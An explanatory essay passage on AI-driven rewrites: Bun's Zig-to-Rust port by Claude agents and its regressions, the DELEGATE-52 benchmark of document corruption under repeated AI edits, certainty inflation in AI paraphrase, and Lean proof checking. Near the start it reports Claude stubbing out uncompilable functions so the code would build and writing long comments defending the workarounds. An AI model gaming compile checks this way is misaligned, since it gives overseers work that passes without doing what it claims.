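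A more worrying false start came next, when Sumner asked Claude to get all the crates to compile. Claude began replacing functions that would not compile with stubs, which have the right name and inputs but don't do what the function is supposed to do. A stub for a function that measures free disk space, for example, might always return zero. Claude also wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within a few hours Claude stopped doing both.

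His general policy was to correct the instructions and let the agents redo the work, rather than patch individual files himself. The agents tend to repeat a mistake, which is a danger of AI rewriting, but it also means that once somebody notices the mistake, one new sentence in the guide can fix every copy of it.

Rust's automatic memory handling also caused errors. In one place, Bun called an outside library to close a connection. The library closes it a moment later and needs the connection's memory until then, but the Rust code released that memory right after the call. The library would then have used the released memory and released it a second time. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but one of the reviewing instances of Claude, which had seen only the change and not the reasoning behind it, found the error.

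### Four regressions

Sumner described four of the 19 known regressions in detail. The code below is a simplified form of his examples.

The first regression came from an assertion, a line that stops the program if something that should be true is false.

```text
// Zig: insertStale runs in every build
assert(graph.insertStale(file) == expected);

// Rust: release builds drop the whole line
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);
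```

Programmers use debug builds while working and ship faster release builds to users. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the code in its brackets runs in both kinds of build. Release builds leave out Rust's `debug_assert!` and everything in its brackets. In this case, the code in the brackets added a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page while someone edits it. Some projects built with React, a popular toolkit for web pages, then failed with a browser error in release builds but worked in debug builds.

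Another regression affected text files encoded in UTF-16, which stores text in pairs of bytes. If a damaged file has an odd number of bytes, one is left over.

```rust
// buf holds 7 bytes: three pairs and one left over
cast_slice(&buf)                     // crashes
cast_slice(&buf[..buf.len() & !1])   // ignores the last byte
```

Bun's old Zig helper ignored the extra byte when its input had an odd number of bytes. The Rust function that replaced it requires complete pairs of bytes, so Bun crashed on a file it used to read. The fix rounds the length down to an even number, which restores the old behaviour.

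The regression in how Bun stores file names involved three things. Bun keeps long names in one large list, which continues in extra blocks when the list fills up.

```rust
// Zig calculated this value, and it came to 2048
pub const BSS_OVERFLOW_BLOCK_SIZE: usize = 64;
```

Claude had not worked out the right value, so it wrote 64 and added a comment calling it a stand-in until a later phase. Nobody replaced it in time, and the maximum number of file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects that had never come near the old limit exceeded the new one. Claude had also faithfully copied an old mistake from the Zig code, so at the limit the program used a slot just past the end of an array. Bun's Zig builds for Linux and macOS didn't check for this and would have overwritten other memory. Rust does check, so Bun crashed, which is usually better than corrupting memory.

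The regression in coloured text depended on the order of two steps. Bun's messages contain markers such as `<r>`, which resets the colour.

```text
message:  "{name}<r>"

Zig:   1. replace <r> with a colour code    2. insert the name
Rust:  1. insert the name    2. replace <r> in the finished text
```

In Zig, the compiler processed the markers before the program ran, so nothing in a name could affect them. One command prints package names as clickable links, and the code for a link ends in a backslash. In the Rust version, that backslash came directly before the marker `<r>` and cancelled its special meaning, so the package `oxfmt` appeared on screen as `oxfmtr`.

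### Why the tests missed them

Sumner wrote that most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means different things. The assertion is the clearest example, and the coloured text is nearly as clear. The file-name crash fits this description only partly, because its immediate cause was an unfinished constant.

Bun's test suite evidently didn't test the affected features under the unusual conditions that triggered these errors: page refreshing in a release build, an odd number of bytes, more than 270,000 file names and a backslash immediately before a colour marker. Thousands more tests with ordinary inputs would not have caught them.

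A mechanical translation also makes errors of this kind hard to see. Keeping the new code close to the old helps a reviewer find a missing line or a changed condition, but matching lines can look correct even when they behave differently in the two languages. Differences between Zig and Rust can introduce errors that the existing checks were not built to catch. Bun's tests were written when nobody needed to ask whether an assertion would be removed from the release build.

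These errors are easy to search for. Once a programmer knows that `debug_assert!` can remove code the program needs, a text search will list every other place to check. The unfinished constant was even easier to find because a comment marked it as unfinished.

### The backlog three weeks later

Many similar comments remained, because Claude had left a marker wherever it could not finish a translation with confidence. In early June, Sumner (2026) reported in *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* that agents had gone through 2,327 of these markers. About 1,240 were out of date, and about 495 led to a code fix or the completion of a deferred check. Another 101 stayed in the code because the changes they called for were too risky to make in bulk.

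Some of the repairs fixed features that had not worked. The function for opening a web page never launched the browser. On Windows, many different system errors all appeared as "Unexpected". In release builds, looking up a name longer than 256 bytes in one kind of table crashed the program. Bun's test suite had passed despite such faults, so they were silent errors until the audit.

Many of the 495 items only restored internal checks or sped something up, so not all of them are regressions. Sumner did not count how many changed what users saw. A month later he published a total of 19 known regressions, which may include some of these items. It probably doesn't include all the ones that changed behaviour, given how many appear in his summary alone.

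Fixing the code that reloads a running server exposed another bug. The program could now reach code that had been unreachable, and that code crashed when someone started a second server. This time an existing test caught the bug.

An automated reviewer also found old Zig mistakes that Claude had preserved. In the font code, a condition was probably the wrong way round, according to a comment there. The page layout code rejected a valid way of leaving a cell unnamed. A counter for shared resources left out one user in rare cases, which a comment described as a "latent bug" from the original. Copying these mistakes was sensible, because if a port also corrects old behaviour, nobody can tell whether a difference between the versions is an improvement or a mistake. But a faithful port therefore removes only the errors that the new language prevents, and somebody has to find the others later.

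The same clean-up deleted the remaining references to Zig from the comments, in a sweep of about 18,000 lines. Some of these references had pointed to the exact Zig line that a piece of Rust code came from.

### Nineteen regressions and 128 fixes

In July, Sumner compared the rewrite's 19 known regressions, all fixed by then, with 128 bugs that occurred in the last Zig version but not in the Rust one. The rewrite introduced one known regression for every 28,000 lines of Zig, which is very good for a change that replaced the entire program.

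It is also a minimum, because a regression becomes known only when somebody runs into it, recognises it as new and traces it to the port. Bun had not yet made a stable release of the Rust version, so most of the experience with it came from people who tried early builds and from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which had included it since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* that Claude Code included the Rust version, by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. Claude Code has many users, but it is one application and uses the same parts of Bun repeatedly, so an error in a part it never uses could stay hidden.

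The count of 128 fixes is uncertain too. The team had kept working on the program for almost two months after the merge, and some of those bugs could have been fixed in Zig. But automatic memory release probably removed some leaks that nobody had reported, which the count would not include.

The largest measured improvement was in memory use. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times in one process, the last Zig version ended up using 6,745 MB and the Rust version 609 MB. The team had tried to fix the memory leaks in Zig but wasn't confident enough in the fix to merge it.

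The true number of regressions would have to be almost seven times the known number for the port to have added more bugs than it removed. This seems unlikely but not impossible. The comparison also counts a wrongly coloured letter the same as a crash.

### After the stable release

Bun 1.4, the first stable version written in Rust, came out on 20 August, 100 days after the last Zig version. Two weeks later, the release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed at least 15 fixes for regressions in 1.4.0. In 1.4.0, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out early. On some Macs connected to a private network, Bun could no longer find that network's servers. On Windows, it could not start certain older programs.

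The notes do not separate the port's errors from those of other changes. The release post, *Bun 1.4* (2026), reported more than 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3, many new features and complete rewrites of two networking modules. The known total would stay at 19 if none of the 15 regressions came from the port, and rise to 34, still far below 128, if all of them did and were new.

Later updates also introduced regressions, on a small scale. Version 1.4.2 had to fix one from 1.4.1, in which Bun gave two variables the same name and the resulting program would not load. Some regressions after a release are therefore normal for this project, even without a port.

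Some differences were deliberate. *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a migration log by the Japanese developer エンジニアノート, lists four things that broke in the move from Bun 1.3 to 1.4. One was a command that used to return all the waiting data but now returned only the first piece, so a program that called it once would lose the rest. The log refers readers to Bun's official list of incompatible changes. A deliberate change can disrupt a user's program as much as a mistake can, but only mistakes should be counted as regressions.

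Other companies had good experiences. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on its servers, had found that Bun 1.3 leaked memory and that database connections did not recover after a pause. These failures did not recur when Prisma tested the Rust version, and it launched its service on that version. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) announced at the end of October that Trigger.dev, a service for running background tasks, was moving from Bun 1.3.3 to 1.4.4.

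### The critics

The most prominent critic was Andrew Kelley, who created Zig. He also had a stake, since the port took away Zig's best-known user and his foundation had already lost Bun's donations of $60,000 a year. Kelley (2026) admitted in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that he had not thought the technology was ready for such a port, but that Sumner had managed it.

Kelley objected mainly to the evidence from the tests. The old version of Bun had passed the same tests, even though it was full of the bugs that Sumner gave as his reason for leaving Zig. Kelley asked why anyone should trust those tests to find the mistakes in a million lines of unreviewed code.

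This is right about tests, and the four regressions support it. But Sumner's case only requires the new version to be better than the old one, not free of bugs as Kelley supposes, and the Rust compiler provided an extra check on the memory errors that the tests had been missing. Neither the tests nor the compiler covers an ordinary mistake in a situation that no test includes, and most of the published regressions were mistakes of this kind.

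Calling the port "unreviewed" is fair only if AI reviews don't count. At least two instances of Claude reviewed every line, and Sumner himself compared a lot of the Rust code with the Zig, though far from all of it. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defended the port on the grounds that Sumner had used a guide, a trial, reviews and staged tests rather than a single request. These measures should reduce the number of errors, but they don't show how many remain.

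Sumner has since asked for more than a passing test suite. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) presented a port of Microsoft's program for finding type errors in TypeScript code. The port passed all 51,210 official checks. He wrote that such tests are not enough for a program this complex, so the team also deliberately misconfigured 72 well-known projects and compared the two programs' output. Every error had to match in file, line, column and error code.

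Kelley also disputed some of the benefits. He argued that the work that made Bun smaller had nothing to do with Rust, and that a technique Sumner credited with a 2 to 5% speed gain had always been available in Zig. Sumner's figures partly support him on size. The port alone saved 3.8 to 6.8 MB, mainly because the old code had overused one of Zig's features, and other work accounted for the rest of the reduction. Comparing Bun before and after the port therefore overstates what the port achieved. In the August release, the standard Linux version was 77.0 MB, down from 88.5 MB, while the Mac versions were slightly larger than before.

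They also disagree about whether the Bun team fuzz-tested the Zig version. Sumner wrote that it had done so around the clock, but Kelley wrote that the Bun team had told his own team it did no such testing.

Another criticism concerns the port's use of Rust's `unsafe` keyword, which marks code where programmers can do things the compiler cannot check. In July the port used it about 13,000 times, covering roughly 27,000 of 780,000 lines. In August, Piirainen argued in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that this many unsafe blocks suggested the port had not delivered the memory safety that was the reason for doing it.

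Sumner answered that 78% of the unsafe blocks are a single line, often a call to a C or C++ library, and that their number would fall as the team tidied the code. The Zig version had no such marker, so a developer looking for risky memory handling had to consider the whole program. Now most of that search can concentrate on a few per cent of the code. But that percentage understates the risk, because a mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt memory that safe code uses. *2026 W20* (2026), a digest of that week's changes, described a serious error of this kind in one of Bun's basic data structures. The developers fixed it around the time of the merge, while adding a tool that looks for such errors.

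The last complaint was about cost. The $165,000 covers the work up to the merge, but Lockwood's *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026) pointed out that the work continued afterwards. Open pull requests from Bun's automated account rose from 1,277 to 2,475 between 9 and 27 July. Lockwood guessed that the total bill might be approaching $800,000, based on an imagined cost of $10,000 a day. Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests in August and listed release dates that Sumner had announced and missed, beginning with 7 July.

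Some of that delay came from new features, but the translation took 11 days and the stable release came 98 days after the merge. In those 98 days, Claude did 11 rounds of security review, and a new fuzzer ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests. This is what the earlier cost model would predict.

### Other ports in 2026

Anthropic reported that its developers had ported ten code packages in about a month. The only one it described besides Bun was an internal tool that Mike Krieger, who helps lead a product group at the company, moved from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. The tool's build time for one platform fell from about eight minutes to two seconds.

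Krieger's first two attempts are the closest thing to a documented failure. He completed the whole port twice, each time discarding the result and revising the rules, and kept only the third version. Anthropic does not explain what was wrong with the first two. When such work cost much more, discarding even one complete port would have been a serious loss.

This tool had no test suite that could run against both versions, so Krieger used differential testing, which compares the old and new programs on the same inputs. Claude wrote a script with seven realistic scenarios, and agents fixed the differences until the two programs matched on all seven. Claude then designed a larger set of tests and ran it for four nights in a row, finding and fixing small faults that the seven scenarios had missed.

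Anthropic published no count of regressions for Krieger's port. The tool has far fewer users than Bun to find regressions, so a low count would be weaker evidence that few exist.

Two programs that AI wrote from scratch, Anthropic's C compiler and Cursor's web browser FastRender, had gone months without a commit by late July, according to Lockwood. They may have been only demonstrations, and neither was a rewrite of a program that people already depended on.

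Published accounts probably make ports look more successful than they are. Anthropic advises developers that the worst outcome is now to delete the work and try again, and few people publish accounts of ports they deleted. In FrontierRefactor, which counted every attempt, agents porting whole packages changed the program's behaviour about two-thirds of the time. Those agents did not have Sumner's guide, his reviewers or 11 days of his attention, so the benchmark may overstate the failure rate of a well-run port, but most teams that try one won't have all of those things either.

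## Do documents and arguments keep their meaning through repeated AI edits?

People found Bun's regressions by running the program and watching it fail. They can't test a ledger, a recipe or a scientific argument this way. If an AI system changes a figure in one of these, or turns "may cause" into "causes", the document still opens and reads well, and the error stays until somebody compares the document with an older version or relies on it.

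Such errors are also hard to count, because someone has to know the correct result of each edit. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing every edit with its inverse. In its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, a model changes a document and then tries to undo the change. Perfect edits would restore the original, so any difference in content is damage.

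### How DELEGATE-52 works

The benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, genealogy, music notation and Python programming. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token averages about three-quarters of an English word) and five to ten pairs of editing instructions. It also contains 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the edits don't require, because people rarely give an AI system exactly the files it needs.

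Every edit happens in a new session with no memory of earlier edits. The model receives the files and one instruction, and returns the edited files. Laban told VentureBeat that the models aren't told whether a task is a forward or a backward step, so they can't simply undo the previous edit. Ten consecutive round trips make 20 edits. Most environments have fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so some pairs are used twice.

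For each field, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with the original. A recipe's score depends 40% on the ingredients, 40% on the steps and 20% on the tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. They also tried the cheaper method of asking GPT-5.4 how similar in meaning two documents were. When the documents were similar in length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores, and AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly.

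A model could get a perfect score by returning every document unchanged. To rule this out, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 edits, and in 93.8% of them the tested model had carried out at least part of the instruction. In about one edit in six it had carried out only part. Partial edits are easier to reverse, so the published scores are probably slightly too high.

### One round trip on a small ledger

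One of the accounting environments uses the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The forward instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the backward instruction is to merge them into one ledger in date order. Here is an invented ledger with five entries.

```text
2025-03-02   Pizza for workshop     food         48.00
2025-03-02   Train to Boston        travel       61.50
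2025-03-05   Soldering irons        equipment   120.00
2025-03-09   Refund, train ticket   travel      -61.50
2025-03-11   Snacks                 food         17.25
```

Suppose the model writes separate files for food, travel and equipment, but drops the minus sign from the refund when copying it into the travel file. In the next session, it merges the three files without making any new errors, but the minus sign is still missing.

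```text
2025-03-02   Pizza for workshop     food         48.00
2025-03-02   Train to Boston        travel       61.50
2025-03-05   Soldering irons        equipment   120.00
2025-03-09   Refund, train ticket   travel       61.50
2025-03-11   Snacks                 food         17.25
```

All five entries are present and in order, but the total has risen from 185.25 to 308.25. This ledger scores 80% under a rule that counts correct entries (four of five) and 95% under a rule that counts correct fields (19 of 20). A benchmark score of 75% therefore means that the document lost a quarter of its points under a rule designed for its domain, not that a quarter of its words are wrong.

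Laban and colleagues also count entries to split each loss into deletion and corruption. If the merged ledger had only four of the five entries, a fifth of the content would count as deleted. Here all five remain, so the whole loss counts as corruption, which is harder to notice because the file is no shorter than before.

The score can't show which of the two edits went wrong. It also doesn't measure the quality of the split, so a clumsy split that is easy to merge would score as well as a good one.

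### What 19 models lost

The table gives the average share of content that five of the 19 models preserved. The last column is the share of runs that lost ten points or more in at least one round trip.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
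| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 69.9% | 60.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The first three were the strongest models in the test, and they lost about 25% on average. All 19 together lost about half.

Python was the main exception. Seventeen models preserved at least 98% of the Python files, the threshold for calling a model ready to work unsupervised in a field. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that threshold in 11 of the 52 fields, and no model met it in more. In a closer analysis of GPT-5.2, repetitive, heavily punctuated documents survived better than ordinary prose. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting it or sorting it into categories, did more damage than local changes.

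The Python result is only somewhat reassuring, because the files are short and undoing a precisely specified edit is easier than the tasks in FrontierRefactor, where even newer agents often changed what a program did.

Longer documents degraded more. In a test on five fields, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents with about 1,000 tokens after 20 edits, but only 59.9% of those with about 10,000. Removing the unneeded files raised its score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%.

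When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read and write files and run code, all four scored lower than they had without tools. The average drop was six points, and GPT-5.4 lost about three. Laban argues in VentureBeat that models can't reliably write a program on the spot for an unfamiliar type of file, so they fall back on retyping the whole file. He recommends narrow tools made for one format, such as a tool that moves a ledger entry from one file to another without retyping it and so can't drop a minus sign.

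Better models also made errors that were harder to notice. Deletion accounted for 70 to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22 to 27% for the two Claude 4.6 models. The rest of the loss came from content that remained but was wrong.

### Rare, large failures

A typical run went through several round trips almost unharmed and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These large failures caused 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and Claude Opus 4.6's. The pattern is not visible in the averages, which fall smoothly and suggest gradual damage.

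This pattern makes spot checks unreliable. Suppose one edit damages 20 entries in a 200-entry ledger, which is roughly the smallest failure that counts as large. If the damage is scattered, a reader who checks ten entries at random has about a one in three chance of finding nothing wrong. If the damaged entries are consecutive, perhaps because the model misread one month, and the reader checks ten consecutive entries, that chance rises to about 85%.

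Early checks are also misleading. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a large failure in the first round trip, but 38.1% had one by the tenth. Someone who stopped checking after the first round trip would have missed large failures in about 32 of every 100 documents.

VentureBeat concluded that people need to review the work throughout rather than once at the end. This is sound advice, though following it takes time. A final check is also harder in real work than in the benchmark, because real edits are supposed to make the document different from the original.

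### Why the loss doesn't simply compound

Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 96.8% of the content in its first round trip. If each later round trip had preserved 96.8% of whatever was left, the result after ten would be

0.968¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

or 72%. The real figure was 80.9%, so compounding predicts a loss of 28% when the model actually lost 19%.

| Round trips | Predicted by compounding | Measured |
|---:|---:|---:|
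| 1 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| 7 | 79.6% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 80.9% |

The prediction is nearly right for five round trips, then becomes less accurate because edits can repeat, and repeated edits do less harm. Every environment has at least five pairs of edits, so none can repeat before the sixth round trip. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat a single pair ten times, it preserved about 87% of the content, compared with 67% for a mixture of edits on the same documents. Presumably a model that has already mangled a date will often leave it mangled, and the score can't fall twice for the same date. Laban and colleagues suspect that ten different edits would have done more damage than their main results show.

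Compounding an average also gives the wrong result when some documents are much more fragile than others. If 90 documents out of 100 never lost anything and the other ten lost 32% of what remained in every round trip, the average after one round trip would be 96.8%, the same as Gemini's figure. After ten round trips, the fragile documents would have almost nothing left, but the other 90 would be intact and the average would still be 90%. Gemini's documents were not that sharply divided, but 62% of its runs had no large failure.

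Neither explanation should reassure someone who needs to make many different edits to a kind of document that is easily damaged. For that person, 72% may be a more accurate figure than 81%.

### Objections to the benchmark

After the paper's title drew a lot of attention, Microsoft, where all three researchers work, published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a deliberate stress test of work with little human involvement, and puts the loss at roughly 19 to 34% for strong models and under 1% for Python. It also notes that production systems can reduce such losses with specialised tools and with verification loops, similar to the repair loops for failed refactorings.

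This is plausible for a ledger, where a loop could catch the missing minus sign by comparing the total before and after each edit. It is much harder to think of a similar check for a paragraph of prose. Microsoft gives no figures for how much production systems reduce the loss.

Another fair objection is that few people ask for 20 major reorganisations of a document without ever looking at it. But most working documents are longer than these, and real instructions are usually vaguer.

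The biggest problem with the DELEGATE-52 results is their age. The newest model tested dates from March 2026, and nobody appears to have published scores for models released since. GPT models' scores rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, and Laban told VentureBeat that if this continues, models will soon reach the top of the scale. The 25% figure therefore probably overstates the loss for the best models of December 2026, but nobody can say by how much.

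The problem remained in July 2026, when the *DocOps* benchmark found that agents did substantially worse on tasks that required them to track many dependent steps and preserve a file's structure. *WordEval*, from November 2026, tests edits to Word files for faults that don't show up in the visible text or a screenshot.

DELEGATE-52 also can't test whether a correction reaches every place it should. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) gives the example of a workbook that puts California's electricity total for January at 20,705,477 megawatt-hours when the source records imply 20,075,477. An agent should correct both the workbook and the chart in the accompanying slides, but leave the source records alone. Telling it to change as little as possible prevents it from rewriting the records, but not from missing the chart.

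### A paragraph before and after

Written arguments depend on details that no total or parser covers. This invented paragraph comes from a report on pressure valves.

> A *failure* is a loss of pressure lasting more than ten seconds. Among the 40 valves we tested from the 2023 batch, failures were more common after storage below freezing, which may have hardened the seals. For valves from this batch, follow the storage instructions in section 4.

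An editor asks an AI system to make the report clearer and shorter, and it returns this.

> Storing valves below freezing hardens their seals and causes leaks. Follow the storage instructions in section 4.

The new version is about a third of the length and easier to read. It also contains five errors.

| Error | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | Cold "may have hardened" the seals | Cold "hardens" them |
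| Association turned into cause | Failures were "more common after" cold storage | Cold storage "causes" them |
| Wider claim | 40 valves from one batch | All valves |
| Swapped term | "Failure", with a definition | "Leak", without one |
| Broken cross-reference | Section 4 covers storage | Section 4 now covers disposal |

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which examines how well AI systems support medical claims with quotations, classifies the first three changes as strength inflation, causal upgrade and scope inflation. Each makes a claim broader or firmer than its evidence. They can result from a reasonable attempt to cut padding, since hedges often look like padding. But *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) argues that words such as "may" and "suggests" can help define a claim.

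The swapped term is a different sort of error. A valve can leak slowly for years without losing pressure for ten seconds, and a jammed valve can lose pressure without leaking. A defined term has to stay the same in both reports and informal proofs, even though good style advice tells writers to vary their words.

The broken cross-reference is the hardest to notice, because the words "in section 4" haven't changed. While shortening the report, the AI system merged sections 2 and 3, so the storage instructions moved to section 3. Comparing the two paragraphs can't reveal this. In a safety document, the error could lead an engineer to follow the wrong instructions. *LEDGER* (2026) presents an editing system that records which parts of a document depend on which others, and its 1,900 test cases include moving and renumbering sections.

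*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) offers a useful test for the other errors, which is to look for a situation that the original allows and the rewrite rules out. If the seals had hardened because they were old, for example, the original paragraph would still be true, but the rewrite would be false. The test works even when nobody knows what happened to the seals.

### How often AI makes claims stronger

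The best-known evidence is about summaries and comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), in which Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they came from. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the limits on who or what it applied to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One trial had compared two doses of the drug dulaglutide with a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the doses, the placebo comparison or the trial's length.

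Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of GPT-4o's summaries of them and 89 of Llama 3.3's. For 100 full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by medical experts. Only the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in how often they had broad conclusions.

Some of these changes wouldn't mislead readers, since "was associated with" and "is associated with" often mean the same thing in practice. Summaries, unlike most revisions, also have to leave things out. The models are also old. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that language models treat unqualified scientific statements as more credible than they should, which may be a cause of the changes.

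Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied a task closer to revision by having five models paraphrase single sentences, which leaves little reason to drop anything. The paraphrase changed how certain the sentence sounded in 37.5 to 64% of cases for scientific findings and 24 to 38% for radiology reports. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one radiology report, lung disease was a possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, but Qwen3 presented it as the definite explanation.

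Repeated paraphrasing made this worse in medicine. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each paraphrase had independently raised the certainty of a fifth of the remaining sentences, the figure would have been 67%, so simple compounding overstates the damage here too. Most of the change in the scientific sentences came with the first paraphrase.

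The exact rates are uncertain because they rely on another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge which of two sentences sounded more certain. When 129 people judged a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with one another only weakly, although the model's judgments matched their average opinion more closely than a typical person's did. The overall shift toward greater certainty is more convincing, because the model judged each pair in both orders without being told which sentence was the original. The five models that made the edits were all fairly small or cheap, and a frontier model might change the certainty less.

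People exaggerate too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which people stated about 30% of scientific findings more strongly as they passed them on through the media. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that AI editors are repeating a human error, which they may spread faster.

### Asking for grammar only

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested AI revision on 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. They gave three small models each draft with an expert's comments and various instructions. Even when told to fix only the grammar or make minimal edits, the models changed the essays' meaning more than the students had in their own revisions, according to a standard numerical measure of similarity in meaning. The models also tended to shift different essays in the same direction.

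This measure may partly reflect style, and the expert's comments, which often concerned content, could have led the models to do more than correct grammar. But these factors don't easily explain the examples. One student had written that, because the perks did not outweigh the cons, "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and reversed the reason, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. That is a reason to think America is ready, but the edit kept the conclusion that it is not, so the sentence is grammatical but its argument makes no sense.

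General instructions to be careful do not reliably prevent distortion. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. DeepSeek's rate of broad conclusions on the medical abstracts rose from 46% to 87%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell slightly. In Belem and colleagues' newer experiments, changing the instructions reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

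Advice also conflicts about temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend lowering it because they saw far fewer broad conclusions at zero. Belem and colleagues found more distortion when a model always picked the most likely word, as it does at zero. The tasks and models differed, so both could be right, and a writer can't assume that either setting is safe.

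### Asking another model to check

*A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) concludes that AI simplifications help outsiders follow a text, but an expert still has to restore the scope and strength of its claims. Experts are expensive, so the obvious alternative is to have another model compare the simplification with the original.

Kaliutau tested how well AI judges detect changes in meaning. He changed one expression in each of 80 passages, such as "some streams" to "all streams". A model then produced a second version of each altered passage by rewording everything except the altered sentence. Four AI judges had to decide whether each version preserved the original meaning, and the correct answer was always no.

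| Judge | Wrongly approved, one change only | Wrongly approved, rest reworded | Wrongly approved, reworded, with checklist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

The same error was much easier for an AI judge to miss when the passage also contained many harmless changes. In one case DeepSeek flagged that "often" had become "always", but called the change minor and approved the passage. AI judges are therefore least reliable on complete rewrites, which most need checking.

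The checklist required the judges to look at every qualification, quantity and causal claim, and to reject any change in certainty. It nearly eliminated wrong approvals by three of the four judges. It may have worked because it was more specific than Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy, and because it was given to a checker instead of the writer.

Kaliutau did not test the checklist on complete rewrites that had kept every claim, so it is unknown how often it leads judges to reject faithful ones. Some of the judges may have been rejecting almost any thorough rewrite. In 20 of the 24 rewrites he reviewed himself, he found a possible change of meaning besides the planted one, and the judges could have been reacting to that. With the checklist, GLM also rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading was different.

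## Does a proof checker make it safe to rewrite proofs?

Checking formal proofs avoids most of the trouble that Kaliutau's AI judges had. Lean finds a mistake among a thousand harmless changes as easily as a mistake on its own, because it rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. A formal proof is therefore about the safest thing an AI system can rewrite, as long as the rewrite doesn't change the statement being proved or anything that gives it meaning.

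### How Lean checks a proof

Most Lean proofs consist of tactics, commands that each carry out a piece of reasoning. The tactic `omega`, for example, proves simple facts about whole numbers, such as that *n* + 2 is greater than *n*. Lean expands the tactics into a fully detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. A mistake in a tactic or in an AI-written proof does no harm, because Lean rejects any proof that fails the kernel's check.

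Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, define refactoring in a way that makes this guarantee precise. Let *S* be the statement of a theorem, *p* its proof, and *E* the environment, meaning all the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems that the proof can use. They write

E ⊢ p : S

when Lean accepts *p* as a proof of *S* in *E*. A refactoring finds a new proof *p*′ such that

E ∪ H ⊢ p′ : S

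where *H* is a set of new helper lemmas, which Lean also checks. The old proof does not appear in the second line, so the new one need not resemble it at all. Bun's developers had nothing like *S*. Their test suite described only part of what Bun should do, whereas *S* is everything the proof has to prove.

The guarantee fails if *S* or *E* changes, or if *H* includes a new axiom. Most such changes still compile.

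| Change | Does it compile? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A step that doesn't follow | No | The kernel |
| `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof | Yes, with a warning | The list of axioms |
| A new axiom | Yes | The list of axioms |
| A weaker statement | Yes | Comparison with a trusted copy |
| A changed definition | Yes | Comparison with a trusted copy that includes the definition |
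| A paper that claims more than the Lean theorem | Yes | A reader |

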